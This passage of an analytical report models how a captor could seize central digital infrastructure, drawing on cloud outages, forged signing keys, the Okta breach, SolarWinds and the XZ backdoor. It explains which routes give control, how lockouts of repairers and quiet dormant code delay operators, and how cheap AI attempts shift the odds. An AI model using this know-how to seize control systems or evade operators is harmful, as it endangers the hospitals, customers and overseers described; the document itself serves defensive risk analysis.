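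For a small firm deciding whether to move to a large provider, the number of attacks therefore matters as much as the quality of the defence. Suppose the firm stops 75% of attacks on its own and the provider stops 99.9%. If the firm would face one attack in a given period, moving makes it safer only if the provider faces no more than 287 in the same period. If the firm would face two, the limit is 575.

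These figures treat a defence as a single barrier. Geer, Jardine and Leverett note that the result reverses when an attacker has to get past several barriers in a row. A central supplier with four independent barriers, each no better than a small supplier's defences, would fall with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, well below the 0.0064 for a majority of ten small suppliers. One company can therefore have much of the protection of many suppliers, but only if no single login or key opens all four barriers.

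Large companies can also be slower to fix security flaws. In data on 300 companies, large firms took 47 days longer than small ones to fix half of their known, unexploited flaws, and 157 days longer to fix three quarters. Most large firms are not cloud providers, though, and a provider that updates all its machines centrally may be much faster. But the update channel it would use is one of the things an attacker would most like to capture.

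The argument for large suppliers is convincing for average losses. If attackers don't single out a large supplier, it only has to be slightly better than its smaller rivals to reduce those losses. To be as safe as they are against a majority seizure, it has to be 31 times better, or about eight times better if there is a 10% chance that the smaller suppliers share a weakness. This evidence neither shows nor rules out an advantage that large.

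### When attempts are cheap

Many people with poor security come to no harm, partly because attacking them isn't profitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker could learn the name and open the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly concludes that attacks that take effort for each victim will reach only a tiny fraction of users. Small suppliers may get some protection in the same way. AI weakens this protection if a program can research each target for almost nothing. Thapa and colleagues list lower costs for attackers, a larger pool of them and less time to respond among the main effects of AI on infrastructure.

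Which arrangement is safer can depend on how easily an attacker can try again. Suppose that 0.2 and 0.02 are the chances of success per attempt rather than per year, that attempts are independent, and that defenders don't stop the campaign. An attacker facing the ten suppliers moves on to another after each success and needs six successes, whereas the central supplier requires only one.

| Attempts | Chance of capturing six of ten small suppliers | Chance of capturing the central supplier |
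|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 20 | 20% | 33% |
| 30 | 57% | 45% |
| 50 | 95% | 64% |

An attacker who can make only ten attempts is far more likely to succeed against the central supplier than against the ten small ones. With 26 or more attempts, the small suppliers become the easier target. An attacker needs 29 attempts for a better-than-even chance against the small suppliers and 35 against the central one. Having to succeed six times against the small suppliers mainly stops attackers who would run out of money, time or patience, and AI could reduce the number of such attackers.

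These results depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A stolen password that fails on Monday will probably fail on Tuesday too. In the extreme case, if each supplier has a one-in-five chance of having a flaw the attacker can use, and a supplier without one can't be breached however often the attacker tries, then repetition adds nothing and the chance of capturing six stays at 0.0064. An AI system therefore helps an attacker much more if it can easily devise a thousand different attempts than if it makes the same attempt a thousand times.

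Whether an attacker can keep trying also depends on what happens when defenders notice a failed attempt. If they noticed each attempt with probability 0.3 and that ended the campaign, the chance of making 29 attempts unnoticed would be about 1 in 31,000. Attempts that take few resources help outsiders most, because being noticed usually doesn't end an outsider's campaign. The US Department of Defense was reported in 2018 to receive 36 million potentially malicious emails a day, and blocking one of them does little to discourage the sender of the next. An insider or an AI agent working inside a company has much more to lose, because the company can revoke their access after a single suspicious act.

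In Varian's chapter, whether an attacker gives up depends on each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it that way. Otherwise, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps going. Suppose a unit of effort costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2, and each stands to gain 10. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker gives up. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 0.5, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.05 and it keeps attacking.

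If AI cut costs for attackers and defenders by the same proportion, this comparison would not change. Centralisation might still shift it in the attacker's favour. An attacker who seized a central supplier could exploit all of its customers, while the supplier may set its security budget based only on its own losses.

### What would have to be measured

At the original values, before accounting for shared weaknesses, detection or repeated attempts, the central supplier is about three times as likely as the ten small ones to yield a majority. Small changes are enough to remove that difference. The table shows, for each quantity changed on its own, the value at which the two arrangements become about equally safe or the ten become less safe.

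| Quantity | Original value | Value that removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaching each small supplier | 20% | just over 25% |
| Chance of breaching the central supplier | 2% | 0.64% |
| Small suppliers needed for control | 6 | 5 |
| Chance that all ten share a weakness | 0% | 7% |

Counting breaches is unlikely to measure breach rates this precisely. Ten years of perfect records on ten suppliers would give 100 observations, and if the true rate were 20%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 12% and 28%. The central supplier's rate is even harder to measure because there is only one such supplier. Ten years without a breach would hardly distinguish a yearly risk of 2% from one of 1 in 157, since the chance of such a run is 82% in the first case and 94% in the second.

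Actual records are also flawed. Geer, Jardine and Leverett complain of reporting biases, incompatible measures and missing denominators, meaning that people count successful attacks without knowing how many were attempted. Suppliers could learn more by having testers attack them and recording how many barriers the testers get past, since partial successes are much more common than complete ones. The testers could also plant harmless intrusions and count how many the staff notice, which would give a figure to replace the 0.3.

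To assess shared weaknesses, someone would have to list the software, cloud regions, login services and update channels that the suppliers have in common, and find out for each whether an attacker could reach them all with one action or would have to repeat it at every supplier. The number of suppliers an attacker would need for control depends on what each one runs and how quickly its customers could manage without it. A regulator could estimate both, but a supplier probably couldn't, because it can't see its rivals' customers.

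The attacker's side of the calculation would have to include the resources each new attempt requires and the losses the attacker would suffer if caught. These are likely to change quickly as AI systems improve, so a year-old estimate may already be too high. The most useful figure would be the number of different attempts an AI system can make against a well-defended target before it runs out of new approaches.

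## Cloud control planes

A cloud provider's control plane is designed to let one action reach many machines at once. A captor's reach would depend on the route an instruction takes from an administrator to those machines. Several large outages in 2025 and 2026 revealed parts of that route.

### From a request to a running machine

Suppose the software company that serves the hospital group needs twenty more machines. One of its engineers sends the request to the cloud provider's API, the address where a service accepts instructions from other programs. The control plane first authenticates her, usually by checking a token or a key.

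A policy check comes next. In Google Cloud, a program named Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quotas, which are limits on use. Service Control runs separately in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) and reads the policies from a database there. This description comes from Google's account of its June 2025 outage, which Ventrata reproduced for its own customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

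A scheduler then picks physical servers with room for the new machines, and the control plane records the choice in a configuration store, a database of what should be running where. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes a program that holds a "lease" on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes by checking the server's state. AWS starts new machines only on servers with a current lease. Another program sends each new machine its network settings, without which it runs but can't communicate. Finally, a load balancer, which divides incoming requests among machines, tests the new ones and starts sending them requests.

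The later stages generally do not repeat the earlier stages' checks, so someone who could write directly to the configuration store might avoid both the login and the policy check.

Many customers run a second control plane on top of the machines they rent. A common choice is Kubernetes, free software that Google developed. An administrator writes a description of the result she wants, such as forty copies of version 7 of a program, rather than instructing each machine. Kubernetes saves the description in its configuration store. A scheduler assigns each copy to a machine, and a small program on that machine starts it. Other programs, called controllers, keep comparing the description with what is running and correct any difference. If a machine breaks, a controller has its copies started elsewhere.

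Changing the version number in a program's Kubernetes description from 7 to 8 replaces the program wherever it runs, and one Kubernetes installation can manage thousands of machines. An attacker who edits the description can replace the program in the same way. If an engineer notices an altered copy and shuts it down, Kubernetes starts another, because the description still specifies it. The engineer has to correct the description, which requires administrator access that still works.

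### Regional and global control planes

A regional control plane manages the machines in one region, while a global one manages them everywhere. Providers generally prefer regional control planes because a fault in one should leave the others working. But regional software may still rely on global data. Google's Service Control is regional, but quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies quota policies to every region almost instantly. Anyone who can write such a policy can affect every region.

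Regions can also depend on one another without their customers knowing. When AWS's Northern Virginia region failed in October 2025, some customers couldn't sign in to the management console for other regions. In every region, users of Redshift, an AWS database for analysing data, couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia.

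### Four outages

The fault behind Google's outage was in code added to Service Control on 29 May 2025, which couldn't handle blank fields. Google released the code region by region and saw no problem, because no policy used it yet. On 12 June, Google added a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash and restart everywhere.

Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, puts the main outage at three hours. It lists more than 70 affected Google Cloud products, including the one that manages permissions and the one that gives customers access to Gemini models, as well as Gmail, Drive and eight other office products. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within forty, using a switch they had built in advance.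 In the Iowa region, however, the restarting programs all queried the policy database at once and overloaded it. A product that runs customers' AI models was the last to recover, about seven and a half hours after the outage began.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had spread its service over three of Google's zones, the separate sites within a region. According to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025), the outage hit all three equally, so GitLab had nowhere to move the work. Its engineers couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down. Their own measurements, which they stored with Google, had gaps, and for a while they couldn't open the handbook that contained their emergency procedures.

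AWS's outage began on 19 October 2025 with the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. One AWS program regularly made plans listing the addresses for DynamoDB, a widely used database. AWS ran three copies of another program, in different zones for resilience, to apply these plans, and two of the copies interfered with each other. One fell behind and replaced a newer plan with an old one. The other then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses.

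The AWS outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, although DynamoDB was back in under three. Leases on the physical servers had lapsed because the program that renewed them relied on DynamoDB. There were so many leases to renew that attempts expired before they finished, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted the program, but then faced a backlog of network settings. Load balancers tested machines that didn't have their settings yet, and took healthy capacity out of service when the tests failed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* names Amazon.com, Signal and Snapchat among thousands of sites and apps that crashed or performed worse.

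Cloudflare runs a content network for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which went into a file that helps its software distinguish people from bots. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that it can react quickly to new attacks. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 entries, and the software that read it crashed. The crash disrupted core traffic for about three hours, and all services were working again in less than six. The outage also affected Cloudflare's login service for companies' internal applications, and most customers couldn't sign in to the dashboard where they manage their settings.

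Cloudflare's engineers lost time because good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. They suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down too.

The longest of the four outages hit Microsoft 365 on 12 November 2026. Microsoft traced it to a problem in an earlier network capacity upgrade and ruled out a cyberattack in an early statement quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). In its final review, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that pass users' requests to Exchange Online, its email service. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft began installing the faulty change in July and that it ran without problems for more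 than three months. By 12 November, about 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline, and an automated system had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, onto the same servers. When North American use peaked, some servers stopped responding and their traffic moved to others, which then failed too.

iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers failed in under two hours, although El Cronista gives this figure for North America only. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem had disabled them. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones.

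IBTimes Australia says the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and reached more than 70 countries. In Britain it affected hundreds of hospitals, family doctors and community services. Some operations were called off, and urgent referrals, including those for cancer, were disrupted. The tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft 365 also returned errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Windows Central says no email was lost, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) cites the final review as saying that some messages never reached their recipients.

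Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a repair, restart it again and put it back. Waiting traffic then overloaded many of the restored servers.

### Damage to buildings

In March 2026 drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. An attack like this can stop the machines in a building, but it does not let the attacker control them. It can also affect machines elsewhere that depend on the damaged site.

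According to Google Cloud (2026), a fault in an underground cable cut the power to a Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026. The emergency generators had a main controller and a backup, but both ran the same logic and read the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on a second cable, which engineers had disconnected from the building for repairs, so neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

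The building housed one of the region's three zones, and the other two kept their power. Customers in those two zones still had trouble, because the work shifted from the failed zone exceeded the spare capacity. The region's control planes also kept sending requests to components in the failed zone and waiting for responses. The main disruption lasted just over six hours.

### What outages show about seizure

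An outage shows how much one fault can affect, but whether someone who seized the control plane could reach as far depends on how the fault spread. Google's policy and Cloudflare's file travelled along channels built to deliver instructions, so anyone able to write to those channels could probably reach just as many machines. At AWS, most of the damage came from services that couldn't work without DynamoDB, and at Microsoft it came from traffic moving onto servers that couldn't handle it. Faults that spread in these ways can disable services without giving anyone control of them.

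Microsoft's outage lasted longest, but it is the weakest evidence about seizure because gateway servers carry users' requests and so belong mostly to the data plane. The July change that introduced the defect is stronger evidence, because it reached gateway servers around the world, and code from someone who had seized control might have spread the same way.

Outages can also understate a captor's reach. Machines already running at AWS and on Google's basic computing service kept working, as expected when only the control plane fails. BTW Media's *One policy every region* explains that applications in this position have trouble only when they need something new, such as another machine, a changed setting or a move to a backup. But a captor has a working control plane and could also use it to stop or replace the running machines.

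A captor needs valid authority as well as reach. These faults came from the companies' own staff and software, which were already authorized to make the changes, so the outages are almost no evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to break in. They are better evidence about insiders, because an employee who can edit a global policy already has the necessary reach. The risk from insiders depends on how many employees can make such edits and whether a second person has to approve them.

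A blank field can crash a program, but to steer one, the captor also needs a valid instruction that does what they want, and each channel limits what an instruction can do. A captor who controlled Google's quota policies could mostly deny service to chosen customers. Control of DynamoDB's DNS records would let a captor send DynamoDB's users to a different computer, but encrypted connections normally check that computer's identity, so most programs should reject the connection. A control plane that starts and replaces machines is much more dangerous because a captor could use it to change the programs themselves.

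Part of the Cloudflare outage came close to steering, though by accident. For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, the service kept running and showed no errors, but the faulty file gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away real people. A captor who could write a valid file might be able to choose which visitors to turn away.

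AI models have similar shared controls. In February 2026 a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted access to every Gemini model on Google's cloud for almost two hours. It was an ordinary outage in which customers received errors, but it shows that one filter's settings can affect all the models at once.

Finally, the captor needs time before the operators respond. The table shows how long operators took in each of the four outages, counted from the first effects on customers.

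| Outage | Time to find the cause | Time until the main disruption ended |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 2 hours | about 3 hours |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | more than 3 hours | almost 24 hours |

A captor who caused obvious trouble might have about this long, or longer, since the engineers in these cases faced no adversary. A captor who kept the service running could have much more time, because a sharp rise in errors alerted the operators to these outages. Google's faulty code went unnoticed for two weeks and Microsoft's for more than three months, because neither did anything visible. The comparison is imperfect because dormant code does nothing for a captor, and once active it may leave traces that a security team would recognise.

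Some safeguards against outages don't work against seizure. AWS had designed its support centre to bypass an internal system that supplies account information if that system failed to respond. In October 2025 the system returned invalid responses instead, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A captured component might also keep returning wrong responses, which the bypass was not designed to handle.

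A reliability fix can make seizure easier. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that it keeps accepting requests when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, where the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share, but it would be dangerous for permission checks, because an attacker who couldn't pass a check could try to break it instead.

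## Identity systems and signing keys

A captor who lacks permission may not need to break the permission check if they can produce proof that they are someone who has it. Most large organisations use single sign-on, in which staff log in once and can then open any service that trusts their identity provider's signature.

### One login, step by step

Suppose a doctor in the hospital group opens the application that sorts referral letters. Because the application doesn't hold her password, it sends her browser to the hospital's identity provider, which asks for the password and usually a second proof, such as a tap on her phone. After verifying these, the identity provider writes a token that states who she is, who issued the token, which service it is for and when it expires. It signs the token with its private key, and her browser sends the token to the application.

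The application then checks the signature with the identity provider's published public key. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, before giving access a service should verify that it trusts the signing key and the issuer, that the token is meant for this service, and that the token is still valid. If these checks pass, the application starts a session and gives her browser a session token so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. When she opens the X-ray archive, the archive also sends her browser to the identity provider, which recognises her and issues a second token without asking for her password.

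A login establishes only who a user is. FusionAuth's *What CIAM Teams Can Learn from the DHS Data Breach* explains that each application must still determine what that user may do. But the application does this by looking up the name in the token, so a token with an administrator's name gets an administrator's permissions.

A signature works because the private key and the public key reverse each other's effect. In a toy version of RSA, a common method, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. To sign the message 4, the identity provider calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16 as the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16³ = 4,096, which leaves the original message, 4. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so there is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

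Anyone who has the private key can produce a valid signature. A thief with the key can write a token that names the hospital's chief administrator, sign it and present it to the application. The thief doesn't need a password or phone approval, because those checks happen before signing and outside the application. The thief also doesn't need to find a flaw in the application, the archive or the cloud console, as long as each can be reached over the internet and accepts tokens signed with the key.

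Someone who can make the identity provider sign tokens doesn't need the key either. An intruder who controls the provider's servers could do this, and so could an employee with enough permissions or a government with the legal power to order it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes the usual division of duties, in which the provider protects the signing keys while the customer sets access policies and reviews permissions. Even if the hospital does its part perfectly, it can do little about any of these threats.

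### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online using tokens they had signed themselves. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several sources link it to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

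Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, but in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to that procedure. It had no alarm to tell staff that an old key was still valid. As a result, the key was still usable about seven years after Microsoft created it.

The key was meant for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, and business accounts had separate keys, but a second failure let it work for both. Customers had asked for a single list of Microsoft's public keys, and when Microsoft provided one, it didn't adequately update the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted a consumer key's signature on a token for a business account. The Board found that the hackers could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world,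 and that they could also have used the key on other applications that trusted Microsoft's identity provider.

The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of how much access the key gave. Microsoft believes the hackers held back to avoid detection. The State Department caught them anyway, because it had paid for a premium log of mailbox access and written its own alerts for unusual entries. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that the tokens were forged. It investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, and nine months later it still didn't know.

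The hackers lost their access when Microsoft invalidated the key, and they almost immediately went back to phishing, or tricking people into giving up their logins. Any new token signed with the invalidated key had to be a forgery, which helped Microsoft trace them. Reading mailboxes gave them no way to resist the recovery, whereas control of administrator accounts might have.

### A flaw that reached across customers

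According to The Stack, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for businesses, that could have let an attacker take over any tenant in the world. A tenant is a customer's separate area of Entra, with its own users and administrators. Microsoft's systems used undocumented tokens that were exempt from customers' security policies, and Mollema could use one requested in his own test tenant to pass as a user in someone else's.

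In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema explains that an intruder could have made any change that a tenant's most powerful administrators can make. They could have taken over accounts, created new ones with any permission, and then reached the customer's Microsoft 365 and Azure services. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 10 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed the flaw everywhere on 17 July 2025, three days after Mollema reported it, and disclosed it on 4 September. Hackread's *Microsoft Fixed Entra ID Vulnerability Allowing Global Admin Impersonation* reports that Microsoft found no evidence in its internal records that anyone had exploited it. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because TechRadar's *This serious Microsoft Entra flaw could have let hackers infiltrate any user* notes that attackers could have used the tokens to impersonate users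 without being logged.

The flaw is strong evidence that seizing more doesn't always require more capability. One expert with a test account found a way into every Microsoft customer's tenant, while a flaw in one company's own login server would have exposed only that company. But centralisation also let Microsoft fix the flaw for everyone in three days, without customers installing anything. Organisations that run their own login servers are also vulnerable to forgery. In the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion, attackers captured such servers and then forged proofs of login, and each victim had to repair its own server.

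### Okta's support system

Okta provides workforce logins for more than 18,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2023). Its 2023 breach began in a system that handled support cases. Bradbury (2023), in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, stressed that this system was separate from the login service, which kept running normally. But customers who reported a problem sometimes uploaded a recording of their browser's traffic, and some recordings contained session tokens. Anyone who copied a live session token could continue the user's session without logging in. According to Krebs on Security, the intruders could then change a customer's accounts, for example by adding an authorised user.

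Okta's chief security officer explained the cause in a second account, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). An employee had saved the password of a support-system account in a personal Google profile, and the intruders most likely got it by compromising that profile or a personal device. Between 28 September and 17 October they opened files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five of them, including Cloudflare, which itself provides logins for other companies.

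As in the Microsoft case, customers noticed first. The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta did not disable the account until 17 October. For 14 days its investigators missed the downloads because they were checking the records created when someone opens a file through a support case. The intruders had gone straight to a list of files, which created a different kind of record.

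Okta's first estimate of what the intruders took was also too low. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* disclosed that the intruders had downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, many of them administrators, which put those users at greater risk of phishing. Okta reported that an outside forensic firm later found no further malicious activity. The intruders hijacked the sessions of only five of Okta's more than 18,000 customers, mainly because the support system held some customers' session tokens but not Okta's signing keys.

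A leak in October 2026 may have a similar origin. Hackers obtained records on about 41,000 staff and contractors of the US Department of Homeland Security. They told CyberScoop that the records came from an Okta single sign-on service the department used (*Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*). Reuters couldn't corroborate this, and Okta said it had no evidence of a compromise, according to The Korea Times' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees* (2026).

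The leaked DHS records could help someone plan a seizure, although they do not include passwords and so gave nobody control of the department's systems. Biometric Update's *DHS identity data leak exposes personnel, operational relationships* counted 55,603 groups in the data. Organisations commonly use groups to assign permissions, so the list may indicate whose login would be most valuable, though a group's name doesn't prove what its members can do.

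### Protecting keys and tokens

In September 2026, the US standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published final guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). The guidelines are voluntary and also apply to tokens used by AI agents. Much of their advice resembles the Cyber Safety Review Board's earlier recommendations, and the Board found at least one large cloud provider already using each measure on its list.

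One measure is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request but is built never to release the key. An intruder on a connected server can't copy the key and use it elsewhere for years. But the device doesn't distinguish false tokens from true ones, so the intruder may be able to get it to sign forgeries. The module is still valuable because the forging stops when the owners remove the intruder, although tokens already forged work until they expire.

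The Board accepted that such devices may not be practical at every scale. A draft of the guidelines, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), would have required them for signing in the most sensitive federal systems, but the final text allows other ways of isolating the key.

Using separate keys for each customer or region limits what a thief can reach with one stolen key. If every organisation had its own key, the 2023 hackers would have needed 22 keys to get into 22 organisations. Separate keys help much less if they are all kept in one store, because a single break-in could take them all.

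Separation also depends on services checking that the right key signed each token, and Exchange Online failed to do this. The Board traced part of that failure to the variety of programs Microsoft used to check tokens, and recommended that each provider use the same one throughout. This loses the protection of variety, but one well-tested program is probably better for a check this important.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token or key is useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* reports that, under the guidelines, tokens should last at most an hour and operators of high-impact systems should replace signing keys at least every 90 days. The 90-day rule would have made a key from 2016 useless by 2017. The one-hour limit would not have hindered the 2023 hackers, because they could sign a new token whenever one expired.

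Practice is far from these limits. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, reported that 64% of the valid credentials it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026).

Short token lifetimes also make everyone more dependent on the identity provider. Suppose it goes down for three hours, and the tokens in use are evenly spread in age. If tokens last twelve hours, about a quarter of users will lose access before it recovers. If they last one hour, everyone will. But a token stolen at a random moment will work for six hours on average if tokens last twelve hours, and for half an hour if they last one.

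A provider can also record every token it issues and have services check each token against that record. A forged token would have no entry, so this check would probably have exposed the 2023 hackers at once. Google has rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible. However, the Board notes that the method can't cover other companies' services that rely on the provider's logins. It also wouldn't help if a captor controlled the identity provider, since the false tokens would be recorded too.

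### Emergency accounts and locked-out repairers

Suppose an engineer at the hospital's software company changes a login rule and accidentally blocks all the staff, including herself. To reverse the change, she has to log in to the identity provider's administration page, but the new rule blocks her there too. The cloud console, the password store and the chat system where her colleagues would discuss the problem all use the same login. Anyone already logged in can keep working only until their tokens expire.

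A small fault in the tokens can have a similar effect. On 19 November 2026, a new release of Cloudflare's login service left out the field that identifies whom a token represents. The fault affected tokens used by programs, according to *Cloudflare Access Issue* (2026), outages.live's copy of Cloudflare's status notice. Applications that checked tokens strictly could refuse them, so more careful customers were more likely to have trouble. Cloudflare withdrew the change.

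Someone who seized an identity system could deliberately lock out the people trying to repair it, who might then have trouble asking for help. Okta's customers, for example, sign in to its support system with the same accounts they use for everything else. An attacker who held a customer's administrator accounts might be able to read any support case about the break-in, while the real administrators couldn't open one.

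The usual precaution is an emergency account, an administrator login that works without the main identity system. The company keeps its password and security key in a safe and sets an alarm that goes off whenever anyone uses the account. Because the account bypasses the company's normal checks, a thief who found the password and key could do great damage. Keeping them in two places, under different people's control, reduces this risk but makes the account slower to use in a crisis. The company also needs to test the account regularly, because the systems it gives access to change and the staff who know the procedure leave.

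An emergency account depends on the identity system that recognises it. If the software company logs in to its cloud through an outside identity provider, an emergency account held directly with the cloud company will work when the outside provider fails. It won't help if someone captures the cloud company's own identity system. An intruder using the Entra flaw, for instance, could have deleted all of a customer's accounts, including the emergency ones. Only Microsoft could then have restored the customer's control, and its staff would have had to work out which claimant was the real administrator without relying on the login.

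## Software updates and package registries

An attacker who can't log in to a company's systems may still be able to get code onto them, because the company's machines regularly fetch and install software from outside. For example, the software company that serves the hospital group probably wrote only a small part of the program it sells. Much of the rest is packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish and update.

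### From source code to an installed update

An update starts as source code, the text programmers write. The people in charge of a project, its maintainers, decide which changes to accept. A build system then turns the source code into files a computer can run. The publisher signs these files with a private key or logs in to an account with permission to publish, then uploads them to an update server or registry. Machines that use the software check for new versions, verify the signature if there is one, and install the update. Many packages can run their own code during installation.

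The build system uses whatever source code the maintainers have accepted, so its output is only as trustworthy as they are. Whoever signs the files usually assumes the build added nothing harmful. A registry treats anyone with the publisher's password or token as the publisher. The machine that installs the update generally can't check any of this. It can check the signature, but a valid signature shows only that someone signed the file with the right key.

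A vendor's update channel carries only software that the vendor builds and signs, and its customers have chosen to trust that vendor. Public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, accept packages from almost anyone. A thief who steals one publisher's account gains control of only that publisher's packages. But other packages may depend on those and install them automatically, so a developer may never have heard of most of the people whose code they run. Someone who took control of the registry itself could replace any package in it, which would be much worse than anything in the cases below.

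### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network as early as January 2019. From February 2020 the intruders inserted malicious code into a file that went out with Orion updates between late March and early June. Once installed, the code lay dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information about the customer's systems and contacted the intruders' servers.

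According to SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, the intruders added their code during the automated build and never changed the company's stored source code, so a programmer who reread the source would have found nothing wrong. The company then signed the altered software and sent it out through its normal update process, as Krebs on Security (2021) describes. Signing gave customers no protection because the intruders had added their code before that step.

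A private security firm found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the first malicious update. The Washington Times (2021) reported concern in the Senate Intelligence Committee that the government might never have discovered the intrusion on its own.

Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The Washington Times gives a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and 100 companies. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it. Others had installed it on servers with no internet access, where the code couldn't contact the intruders. Only a very small proportion of the remaining customers had servers that communicated with the intruders.

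Controlling many machines therefore takes more than delivering code to them. The code has to run and receive instructions, and somebody has to work out what to do in each network. The intruders wanted secrets from a few valuable targets, and hacking more customers would have made discovery more likely.

Still, the intruders had more power than the small number of victims suggests. GAO notes that they could have carried out far more destructive operations. An attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't need to study each network, as the NotPetya attack of 2017 showed. Controlling thousands of different networks takes much more work, and the time of skilled people has probably been one of the main limits on it. If AI systems could do that work at low cost, the small share of networks exploited, 100 out of 18,000, would be less reassuring.

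### XZ Utils

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first improvement in October 2021 and then contributed useful work. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

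On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that would let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that Jia Tan had disguised the backdoor as test data. The script that built it into the program was in the release archive that Linux distributions download, but not in the public source code.

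Luck played a large part in the discovery of the xz backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described investigating logins that used too much processing power and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on 29 March, just under five weeks after the compromised version was released.

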